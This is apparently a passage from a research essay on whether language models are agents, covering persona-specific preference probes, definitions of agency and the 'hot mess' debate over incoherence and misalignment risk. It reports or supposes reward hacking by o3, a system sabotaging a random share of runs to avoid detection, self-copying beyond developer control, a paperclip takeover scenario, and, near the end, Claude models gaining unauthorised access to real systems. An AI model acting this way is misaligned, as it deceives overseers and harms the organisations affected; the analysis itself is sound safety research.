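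Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this space contains a few regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of. They are most confident about the assistant's region. They also see evidence for an "evil" region, because training on quite different kinds of bad advice pushes models in much the same direction. The evidence is weaker for a region they call Aura, after the name Chalmers gave to characters that users believe have become conscious. They acknowledge that the study of 275 roles is the only one of its kind and covered fairly small models.

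They also ran a small experiment on what sustains a persona. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and shifted the stored vectors for the model's own past words about 15% towards the assistant, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one called itself a language model every time. The persona therefore persisted at least partly because the model drew on its own earlier states.

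When a persona changes within a conversation, the new one has access to everything the old one said and planned. This is awkward for the instance-persona view, because a supposedly new agent begins with another agent's memories. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. Those who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but people generally regard him as one man who changed. One can reply that Gage kept the same body, and a conversation has no equivalent. Chalmers considered individuating agents as the instance-persona view does and remarked that they would be "less persistent than model instances but more psychologically unified".

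The model-persona view has the opposite problem. Aura can't remember in one conversation what it was told in another, so if two users tell it incompatible things, a single agent seems to believe both on this view. But someone who lost their account and then got the same model to produce the same character would naturally feel that they had got Aura back.

The conflicting beliefs do not by themselves make preferences incoherent, because different information can justify different choices under one utility function. The model-persona view also suits the way researchers collect their data. They usually ask each question in a new conversation, so the utilities they fit describe what a persona prefers across thousands of conversations. Repeated measurements of Gemma's default scores match closely, which suggests that the assistant ranks tasks fairly consistently wherever it appears.

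### What Gemma's personas have in common

If each persona is an agent, the personas might still share something beyond the network that runs them. Gilg and colleagues examined this possibility with the probe they had trained on the choices Gemma made as the assistant. On tasks left out of the training, the probe's scores correlated at about 0.87 with the assistant's utilities.

The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic. For every task, they inserted a response that carried it out, as if the model had written it, and read the probe's score at the end. With no persona prompt, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than their harmless counterparts on average. When the prompt introduced the cruel persona, Damien Kross, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher. The probe's ranking reversed along with the character's values, even though the probe was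 trained only on the assistant's choices.

The prompt might have changed the score just by changing the text. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate network that turns text into numbers and plays no character. By default, this second probe also scored harmful tasks lower, by 3.23 points. The Kross prompt shrank the gap to 1.01 points but did not reverse it. A prompt for the Aura persona did not reverse the original probe's ranking, so changing the persona is not enough by itself to reverse it.

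The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the score was read at the end of the inserted response. At the end of the user's message, or in Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap narrowed towards zero without changing sign.

The probe predicted the Kross persona's full ranking of tasks much less accurately. Its scores correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. But the assistant's own utilities correlated with Kross's at −0.15, so the probe had picked up something besides the assistant's preferences. For every pairing of the seven personas, a probe trained on one predicted the other's preferences better than the first persona's utilities did. Strengthening the probe's signal on one task and weakening it on the other also changed the choices of all six prompted personas, not just the cruel one. On average, they picked a given task about 5% of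 the time when the researchers weakened its signal and about 95% of the time when they strengthened it.

These results suggest that Gemma's personas use some of the same machinery to represent what they favour. They could still favour different things, just as two critics who both rate films out of five stars can have different tastes.

Shared machinery might still be evidence of a single agent behind the personas. If that agent had its own preferences, probes trained on different personas should all be biased towards them. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. After they removed the part of a probe's scores that matched the persona being predicted, the remainder correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at 0.29 with the assistant's. When they also removed the training persona's influence, what was left resembled several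 personas about equally, with the mathematician slightly ahead of the assistant.

The researchers conclude that there is no clear persona-independent set of preferences. This is only partial evidence against the shoggoth, a hidden agent behind the personas, because they compared the leftover preferences with those of seven known characters. They could have missed an agent whose preferences resembled none of those characters' preferences.

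How much personas share may also depend on whether they are prompted or trained into the weights. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen-3.5-122B, the assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.05. Between Gemma's prompted personas, correlations were typically 0.4 to 0.7. Probes did transfer to characters trained into a smaller Llama model, so it is unclear whether model size or training method made the difference.

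### How finely agents can be divided

If every conflict between choices justified adding another agent, no system could be incoherent. We could assign a separate agent to each question, and some utility function would fit the single choice each agent made. Writing the prompt into the description of the options does the same thing. A function that scores tasks and prompts together contains the same numbers as a set of separate functions, one for each prompt, so it makes the same predictions.

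Treating each conversation as an agent comes close to this extreme. Goldstein's cycle involves three questions, each asked in a separate conversation. If each conversation is an agent, three agents made one choice each, and none of them has cyclic preferences.

One can avoid this result by counting the choices an agent would make as well as those it does make. A conversation, unlike a person, can be copied at any point, and an experimenter could ask each copy a different question. Goldstein's three questions are such a test, since all three conversations start from the same point. On this standard, the cycle belongs to one agent, and a conversation is coherent only if the choices its copies would make are consistent with each other.

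Keeling and Street's treatment of the bard and the queen suggests that another mind should be posited only if it improves the predictions. Goldstein and Lederman also want to avoid dividing a system into too many agents. Positing a separate agent for each question would fail this test, since it predicts nothing. The mathematician persona in Gemma passes because one set of scores for it covers millions of possible choices that the assistant's scores would often predict incorrectly.

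Another reasonable requirement is that one can tell which agent is acting before seeing what it chooses. With personas this is often possible, from the prompt or from the network's activations. Chawla and colleagues inferred several rankings from models' answers to identical prompts. If the model draws one of these rankings at random each time, one cannot tell which it is using before seeing the answer. It would also be odd to call each ranking an agent, because DeepSeek-R1 14B would then contain about four agents that disagree about the half-lives of isotopes.

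Beckmann and Butlin's regions offer a stricter limit, but they may exclude the cases that prompted the proposal. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which a model can play without changing much internally. A model can impersonate Charles Darwin, for example, without having a Darwin persona. The mathematician that Gemma adopts after reading one paragraph could well be such a role. If so, the assistant is playing the mathematician, and the conflicting preferences of the two belong to the same agent. Under a looser criterion, the mathematician would be a separate agent, but so would every other character that a paragraph can describe.

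Treating each persona as a separate agent doesn't remove the inconsistencies within a persona. Gemma 3 27B's choices between gambles violated the triangle inequalities in most of Song and colleagues' tests, even though its persona didn't change. The strict definition therefore excludes Gemma's assistant persona as well as the model itself. The proposal is more useful to interpretationists, who can attribute a mostly coherent set of desires to the assistant without having to explain why a sadistic persona on the same network wants the opposite.

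### Whether any candidate is stable enough

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that any such division will produce a normal agent. They argue that attributing goals or plans to something requires being able to distinguish it from its surroundings and recognise it again, later in the same session and in new ones. Its descriptions and actions must also not contradict each other. They think systems built on language models have difficulty meeting all these conditions because the network keeps no record of past exchanges, its answers vary at random, small changes of wording can have large effects, and everything it learns about the world reaches it as text.

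Perrier and Bennett argue that adding a conversation history or a memory doesn't solve the problem, because the network only receives more text. Whoever edits or shortens that text can change what the system seems to be committed to. If two systems share a memory store, it is also unclear whether they are two agents or one. Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies change too, and answer that a person persists however anyone describes them and that legal practice maintains a company's identity, whereas a language model's identity depends on the words in its prompt. They conjecture that versatility requires this instability, and that a more stable system would be able to do less.

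These are good objections to treating the weights as an agent with a memory. They are weaker objections to treating a conversation as one, because a conversation has a state that changes as it goes on, even if that state is text and what the network computes from it. Sensitivity to wording is also a matter of degree. Perrier and Bennett accept that the extent of the problem is largely an empirical question and recommend measuring how well a system keeps its identity, but they report no measurements. Gemma's assistant kept nearly the same ranking of tasks across thousands of separate conversations, with no memory connecting them.

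They also found it hard to envisage truly autonomous and reliable systems for high-stakes decisions. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was not a high-stakes task, but it shows that a goal can persist through days of largely autonomous work. It is less clear whose goal it was. If each conversation is an agent, no single agent proved the theorem. On the model-persona view, a single assistant proved it across many conversations at once. But that assistant is equally present in conversations about holiday plans, where it does not have the goal of proving the theorem. Its lasting values might explain why it takes up the goals people give it, but they do not include those goals.

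## Definitions of agency that do not rest on consistent choices

Treating a conversation or a persona as the agent keeps the coherence-based definition but changes what it applies to. Another option is to drop the definition, on the grounds that consistent choice is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. People are the clearest examples of agents, yet their choices change when someone rewords the options. And even a system that does nothing can be consistent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock's behaviour is optimal for reducing the flow of water and never inconsistent, but nobody would call it an agent.

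A coherence-based definition can exclude rocks by requiring an agent to make choices, but coherence doesn't explain what choosing is. The main alternatives define agency by whether a system adapts to the consequences of its actions, by what its internal states do, or by how well it pursues one goal in one setting.

### Adapting to consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm meets this definition because it would set a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock in a pipe would stay the same if the pipe became wider.

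Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can aim left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

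and if it aims left, the chance is 0.30. The test is to change *p* or *q*, let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and see whether it aims differently. If *q* falls to 0.1, the mouse should aim left, because the cheese is now usually there. If *q* stays at 0.9 but *p* falls to 0.25, it should also aim left, because the ice will usually carry it to the right.

Further interventions reveal what the mouse is aiming for. If we make its aim irrelevant to where it ends up, and it was aiming for the sake of the cheese, it should stop responding to the cheese's location. If its aim matters again but its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should ignore changes in the ice, which would show that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

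A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished program doesn't adapt to new consequences, but the training process would have produced a different program if the consequences had been different.

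### Whether a frozen model can adapt

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem to fail for the same reason. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related objection that they base on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. They reply that models learn from their context. For example, a model is often better at giving Marie Curie's nationality if the prompt first gives Einstein's and Gandhi's.

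The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues come closer to showing adaptation to consequences than picking up a pattern from examples does. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key in every run. In grids without a door, it usually left the useless key alone. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must have adapted to the text that described the grid. But it adapted imperfectly, picking up a useless key 67% of the time when the key lay on one of two equally short paths.

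Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on how we define the policy. If the policy is the whole function from any text to the next token, the weights determine it and only retraining can change it. If it is the way the model acts after reading a description of its environment, a new description can change it. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the observer includes. They also suggest using ordinary language to tell people that their actions have new consequences, so it seems fair to let a model adapt through its prompt.

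Models can also adapt through retraining. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 broke its promise far more often when its training documents implied that doing so would earn reward, so it responded to a change in the action's consequences.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure also groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve. It would presumably treat Gemma's assistant and its cruel persona as separate agents, because they pursue different outcomes. By the same rule, a thousand copies of Claude working on one proof would count as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard such merging as a flaw, and give an example in which the procedure wrongly combines a person with a robot assistant because both have the same goal.

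### Desires as states that drive choice

Functional accounts identify a desire by its causal role inside a system. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2026) for the view, shared by many philosophers, that desires are evaluative representations that drive behaviour and perhaps have some further role. An evaluative representation encodes how good something is, whereas a descriptive one encodes what it is like. For example, a descriptive state that registers "this is a maths problem" could predict the choices of a model that likes maths, but it would no longer predict them if a prompt made the model dislike maths, because the state would still register the same thing.

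To find a desire in this sense, researchers have to show that a state tracks what the system currently values and that altering the state alters the system's choices. The preference probes trained on Gemma-3-27B provide some evidence of both. Their scores follow many of the changes in preference that prompts and personas cause. In the first experiments, strengthening the signal shifted choices by about 17%, and only between tasks the model was already undecided about. Gilg and colleagues later produced much larger shifts.

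Theorists disagree about what counts as a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, which combine a language model with other components that help it act in an environment. Under narrow dispositionalism, having a desire means being disposed to behave and think in certain ways, and language agents can have desires. Under psychofunctionalism, a desire must play the role that an empirical theory of human cognition gives it. Language agents may have no desires in this sense, because their internal workings are so different from those of people. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin argued in 2024 that many language agents are agents but probably have no desires, since a desire must do much more than represent a goal. His view implies that something can be an agent without having desires.

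Whether a system is an agent may also depend on how it learned. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) defends the claim that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning, which learn to reproduce given answers, are not. A model trained only to predict text would presumably not qualify, but one also trained by reinforcement learning might.

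A system can make coherent choices even if its preferences don't guide its other behavior. The models in *Do LLMs have desires* ranked outcomes consistently but wrote no better when good writing would bring about an outcome they ranked highly. On a functional account, a ranking that affects only the answers used to measure it is not a desire. One commenter asked whether post-training could have broken the link between preferences and effort. The experiments can't show whether it did, because every model had gone through post-training.

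Goldstein and Levinstein have a different doubt about models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The user's prompt sets the goal, so they consider the desires we attribute to the model "parasitic on explicit instructions". But where a goal came from is not obviously part of its causal role. An employee may work hard for a year on a project that a manager chose, and we can still explain the employee's choices by a desire to finish it. We just learn less from that desire about what the employee would do under another manager.

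### Goal-directedness relative to one task

A third approach is to measure how strongly a system pursues a particular goal in a particular setting. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If *R* is the system's result on a task, *R*₀ the result of acting at random, and *R*\* the best result that a system with the same capabilities could achieve, then

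GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*\*] − E[*R*₀]),

where E is an average over many attempts. Suppose the task is to stack two blocks into the tallest possible tower. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually achieves 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it does its best, because the formula compares it with its own abilities.

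Everitt and colleagues estimated those abilities by testing each part of the task separately. In the tower task, a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked models only to estimate a block's height and recorded how far off the estimates were. They then simulated how tall a tower each model would build if it measured just as carefully during the full task.

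Most of the eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given plan, but lost this advantage when it also had to make the plan.

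The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a lasting property of a model. It also changed with the prompt, but only moderately. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities allowed. However, all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers tested the effect of encouragement on only one model and one task.

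The method also assumes that a model knows how the parts of a task fit together. A model that could measure blocks but didn't realise that measuring would help it build a tall tower would get a low score for poor planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that models nearly always understood this correctly. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and found its moves broadly consistent with that map. A move that seems not to pursue the goal may therefore be a sensible response to a mistaken belief about where the goal is.

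Everitt and colleagues' formula applies only when the researcher already knows the goal. Xu and Rivera instead ask whether a policy looks like the product of optimisation for *some* goal. One version of their measure is

*G*(π) = P(π | optimising a random reward function) / P(π | choosing a policy at random).

They trained classifiers to estimate ratios of this kind in small simulated worlds. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed in place, and policies that did so tended to get lower ratings. Some reward function makes doing nothing optimal, but few randomly chosen ones do, so idle policies don't score well on this measure, although they can on a pure coherence test. Their language-model experiments were more limited. The classifiers could distinguish models scored on every token during training from models scored on only a few, but that is little evidence of what a model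 was trying to do.

### Four cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to the same four systems. Strict coherence here means that one utility function over ordinary outcomes fits every choice a system makes. Ordinary outcomes do not include the wording of the question.

| Definition | Thermostat | Person who falls for framing | Model whose preferences flip with persona | Model that pursues whatever goal the prompt sets |
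|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict coherence | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent only if the instruction is part of the outcome |
| Mostly coherent behaviour | Borderline | Agent | Depends how often the persona changes | Agent if the instruction is part of the outcome |
| Causal | Not an agent without its designers | Agent | One or more agents, if it adapts to consequences in context | Agent, if it adapts to consequences in context |
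| Functional | No desires | Has desires | Has desires, if internal evaluations drive its choices | Has desires on narrow dispositionalism; doubtful on psychofunctionalism |
| Local goal-directedness | High for keeping the set temperature | High on many tasks | A separate score for each persona and task | High for the goal in the prompt |

Strict coherence gives the oddest results, since it counts a thermostat as an agent but excludes a person whose choices depend on wording. The causal definition excludes the thermostat and includes the person. Someone who chose a medical programme because of its wording would usually switch on learning that the other one would save more lives, which is enough to meet the causal definition.

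The local measure also rates thermostats too highly. A thermostat has one capability and always uses it, so it could score 1. Everitt and colleagues call goal-directedness a key property of agents, but that doesn't commit them to counting everything with a high score as an agent. Their measure would work better if the causal test were used first to exclude systems that don't respond to consequences.

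Only strict coherence rules out the persona-flipping model as an agent outright. Under the other definitions, whether it is an agent depends on facts that a list of its preferences doesn't settle, such as whether it would act differently if its actions had different results. For a model that follows the prompt's goal, the main uncertainty is whether adapting within a context is enough to make it an agent.

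### How much coherence the alternatives need

A defender of coherence can reply that all these alternatives depend on consistency too, because identifying a system's goal requires finding some regularity in what it does. If a system moves towards a square on one step and away from it on the next, with no pattern, there is no fact about whether it wants to reach the square.

The causal definition does rely on this. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right agents and goals, but they assume that every agent maximises expected utility in every decision, whatever the intervention. Without that assumption, a system can adapt without having an identifiable goal. For example, a mouse might aim right when *q* is 0.1, left when it is 0.6, and right again when it is 0.9. An expected utility maximiser would switch direction at most once as *q* rises, because the advantage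 of aiming right changes at a constant rate. This mouse switches twice, so although it responds to the cheese's location, no utility function over where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese explains its choices.

The causal test can therefore identify a goal as long as the mouse responds consistently to changes in one decision problem, even if its other preferences are inconsistent or its preference for cheese doesn't last until the next day.

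Goldstein and Levinstein raise a similar problem for functional accounts by asking whether an internal representation can count as a belief if it doesn't guide behaviour stably across prompts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more generally that methods for finding beliefs and desires inside models are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. The work on Gemma depended on behaviour because researchers trained the probes on scores that ranked all the tasks in a single order. They therefore needed fairly coherent choices under one persona before they could look for a desire.

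Once they have found such a state, its link to the model's choices has to stay the same across prompts, but the ranking can change. If the model picks whichever task the state marks as better, the state can play the role of a desire under both the assistant and the mathematician, even though it marks different tasks as better under each. This requirement is weaker than having one utility function for all prompts, though a system that met it would still have different desires at different times.

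In Everitt and colleagues' measure, the researcher supplies the goal instead of inferring it from consistent choices. Consistency becomes relevant when a model gets a low score. Gemini 1.5 Pro may have stopped measuring because it pursued the goal weakly, or because it was trading accuracy against brevity. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the model trades accuracy for brevity at a similar rate across tasks, though this would test coherence between only two goals.

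AI Impacts also argues for coherence on the grounds that a system with conflicting preferences wastes effort. For example, a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next. On this view, systems that become more coherent will usually become more goal-directed, although this isn't logically necessary.

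The argument applies when one choice undoes another. The three executives can undo each other's choices because they run the same company, but a model that writes a story in one conversation and a proof in another has usually wasted nothing. If the assistant and mathematician personas took turns on one long project, the assistant might undo the mathematician's work, and their conflicting preferences would then make the model worse at finishing the project.

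These alternative definitions therefore require choices to fit together only while they serve the same goal. To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude had to choose thousands of intermediate results that supported one another over 11 days, but it did not need a stable preference between mathematics and stories.

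## Whether incoherence makes AI systems less dangerous

If a system can prove a theorem without stable preferences between tasks, it might also do serious harm without them. Some researchers nevertheless think that inconsistent systems are less dangerous. Their argument concerns misalignment, which means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend:

1. A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe only by pursuing one harmful goal across many situations.
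2. A system whose preferences change with the prompt has no such goal.
3. Such a system is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

The first premise reflects a well-known scenario in which a company tells a very capable system to maximise paperclip production. The system works out that governments might get in its way, and overthrows them. To carry out this plan, it would have to keep wanting paperclips through many tasks with no obvious connection to them.

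The experiments on prompt-dependence don't fully support the second premise. Gemma's ranking of stories and maths problems changes with the persona, but models' aversion to causing harm persists across many tasks. If training can make a good tendency that stable, it could presumably do the same for a bad one. Reward-seeking may be an example, since later versions of o3 sided more with the grader across a range of coding tasks.

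### The survey behind the argument

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein made this argument in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He observed that people are the smartest animals, yet they constantly undermine themselves and change their objectives. He suspected that intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent, and recruited 14 scientists to test the idea. Four of them listed 60 non-human organisms, famous people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, with one person doing two of these jobs. Those ranking coherence considered how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity was from being a self-undermining "hot mess".

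Smarter living creatures, organisations and AI models all tended to rank as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that we should worry less about a superintelligent system relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal. He called the survey a pilot and noted that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He also suggested that clever entities might seem incoherent because people find their plans harder to understand. For example, a crow may undermine itself no more often than a sea anemone, but its behaviour is harder to summarise.

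Even if the ranking is right, less coherent systems could still be more dangerous, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged. He proposed that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If a system's capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction drops from 50% to 20%, its effective capability rises from 5 to 20.

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) makes a similar point with the US Congress, one of the least coherent organisations in the survey. If Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would probably still seek power and other means to its various ends. The notes also quote the researcher Lauro Langosco, who would ask how much influence a system exerts on its environment instead of how coherent it is. On this view, a sufficiently capable system needs only moderate coherence to be dangerous,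 so the first premise overstates how much coherence is needed.

### How to measure error incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey's opinions with measurements of language models. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They looked at tasks with a known right answer and asked how consistent a model's mistakes were. Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Then

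error = bias² + variance,

error incoherence = variance / error,

where the researchers add up the variance and the error over all the questions before dividing. A model that makes exactly the same mistakes every time has an error incoherence of 0. If its answers vary but are right on average, the figure is 1.

Hägele and colleagues compare errors from bias to consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and errors from variance to industrial accidents. In a blog post about the research, they imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and causes a meltdown.

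The measure is easiest to understand for programming tasks, where the model's code either passes or fails a test. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that the model passes with probability *p*. Its average squared error is then 1 − *p*, which splits into squared bias and variance as follows:

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Dividing the variance by the total gives *p*, so the error incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. For a collection of tests, it is the chance that the model would pass on a second attempt, given that it failed on the first. High error incoherence therefore means that the model would pass most of the tests it failed if it were run again.

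The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a logarithmic measure of error that also splits into bias and variance. Other measures gave similar results.

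### Longer reasoning

The most consistent finding was that error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. On the programming tasks, incoherence also rose with the number of actions the model took.

Longer reasoning may only be a sign of harder questions, on which the models were also less accurate. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each question's runs at the median reasoning length. Error incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was similar in both, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result.

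The evidence still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes more varied errors. On some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. A model that runs into an obstacle may also both reason for longer and try something unusual. If length alone were the cause, error incoherence should have risen when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, but it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

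*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026) argues that the variation may have several causes that need different remedies. A model might lose track of something it read much earlier, act without looking up a fact it needed, or consider everything relevant and still make a bad decision. The post suggests rerunning failed attempts with the important information repeated just before the decision. If the mistake disappears, the model had probably lost track of that information. The author expects this to be the most common cause, but reports no such experiment.

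The questions about safety bear more directly on whether models have a stable harmful goal. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that models also give contradictory answers on repeated sampling after narrow fine-tuning, which can produce emergent misalignment. One of its questions is about a model that has found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Contradictory answers are only weak evidence against a fixed goal, because models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to their behavior.

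### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the upward trend was noisy. Error incoherence also rose with size on the hardest questions for Gemma 3 models, but not for Llama 3 models.

In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

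RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), arguing that the small networks had a large bias because they lacked the ability to reach the lowest point, and that there is no reason to think they were aiming anywhere else. This is a good objection, since Hägele and colleagues themselves report that the smaller networks stalled once they could no longer follow the correct path. A consistent lack of skill counts as bias in the formula, just as a consistent wrong goal does.

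RobertM also argues that error incoherence stayed level or fell with model size in most of the experiments, and that the researchers emphasised the results that fitted their theory. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell in four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rises in two of the three main settings. But those two are the 2023 survey, which recorded opinions about AI models, and the artificial task.

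Sohl-Dickstein is more cautious. He thinks errors reliably become less consistent as tasks get longer, but that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make them more consistent on a fixed task. Since smarter models will take on longer tasks, he expects their errors to become less consistent overall. This assumes that those tasks will be as hard for future models as today's long tasks are for current ones, but a task that takes a person a month might be easy for a future system.

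The researchers also expect inconsistency on theoretical grounds, because almost none of the ways a system could move from one state to the next amount to optimising a fixed goal. RobertM answers with a response from Claude, which pointed out that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet language models do it. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison but says that developers have to work for every such property. The argument is then no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a goal to be harder to achieve than anything else they train for. A better reason to expect inconsistency is that small deviations add up over a long run unless something corrects them, and a system acting in the world often can't undo its mistakes.

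### What the ratio leaves out

Error incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while errors become rarer. A model with a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01 has an error incoherence of 0.1. If the squared bias falls to 0.01 and the variance stays the same, error incoherence rises to 0.5, although total error falls to a fifth of what it was. RobertM imagines a much more reliable system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error comes from variance, but we can't infer from this what the system does in the vast majority of cases, when it succeeds.

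Sohl-Dickstein replies that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like, however rare they are. Developers work hard to reduce the number of errors but make little effort to change the mix of bias and variance. He thinks having RobertM's imagined system would be "a much better position to be in", because any unintended goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time.

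In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed with part of the criticism and suggested a more precise name for the measure, "cross-sample error-consistency". The measure does not cover how many errors a model makes, or whether its errors within one run follow a pattern. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* called it "incoherence", and the revised version calls it "error-incoherence".

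The missing information about patterns within a run matters for safety. RobertM objects that the research assumes away deceptive systems, which cooperate until they have a chance to pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people don't want. That is true of a system that sabotages every task. But if a system sabotaged a random 5% of its runs to avoid detection, its error incoherence would be 0.95, even if every act of sabotage served the same goal.

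The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues believe training rewarded roughly the right thing on all of them, so most of the bias they measured probably came from lack of skill. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as other errors shrink, so they recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Their case for reassurance therefore applies only to goals that nobody trained the model to pursue.

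### Error incoherence and prompt-dependence

Error incoherence measures variation between runs, which is different from prompt-dependence. It isn't even defined for Gemma's choice between a story and a maths problem, because neither choice is a mistake. So take a case with a right answer. Suppose that a model should always refuse to copy itself to an outside server, and that researchers test it equally often under two prompts. They could treat the prompts as two separate questions, or pool the answers as if the difference in wording were noise:

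| Chance of refusing under prompts 1 and 2 | Error incoherence with separate questions | Error incoherence with pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The behaviour of the model in the top row never varies on a fixed prompt, so its error incoherence is 0 when the researchers treat the prompts separately, even though its behaviour depends entirely on the prompt. The model in the bottom row behaves the same way under both prompts and fails least often, but has the highest error incoherence.

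In the tests on programming and safety, Hägele and colleagues kept the prompt for each question fixed, so the variance came from sampling. On the multiple-choice questions, they took three samples with each of ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, so the variance in those results came from both sampling and a mild form of prompt-dependence. None of the experiments tested whether a model with a harmful aim under one prompt would keep it under another, which is the subject of the second premise.

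### Harm within a single run

A system can also do harm with a goal that lasts only as long as one task. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

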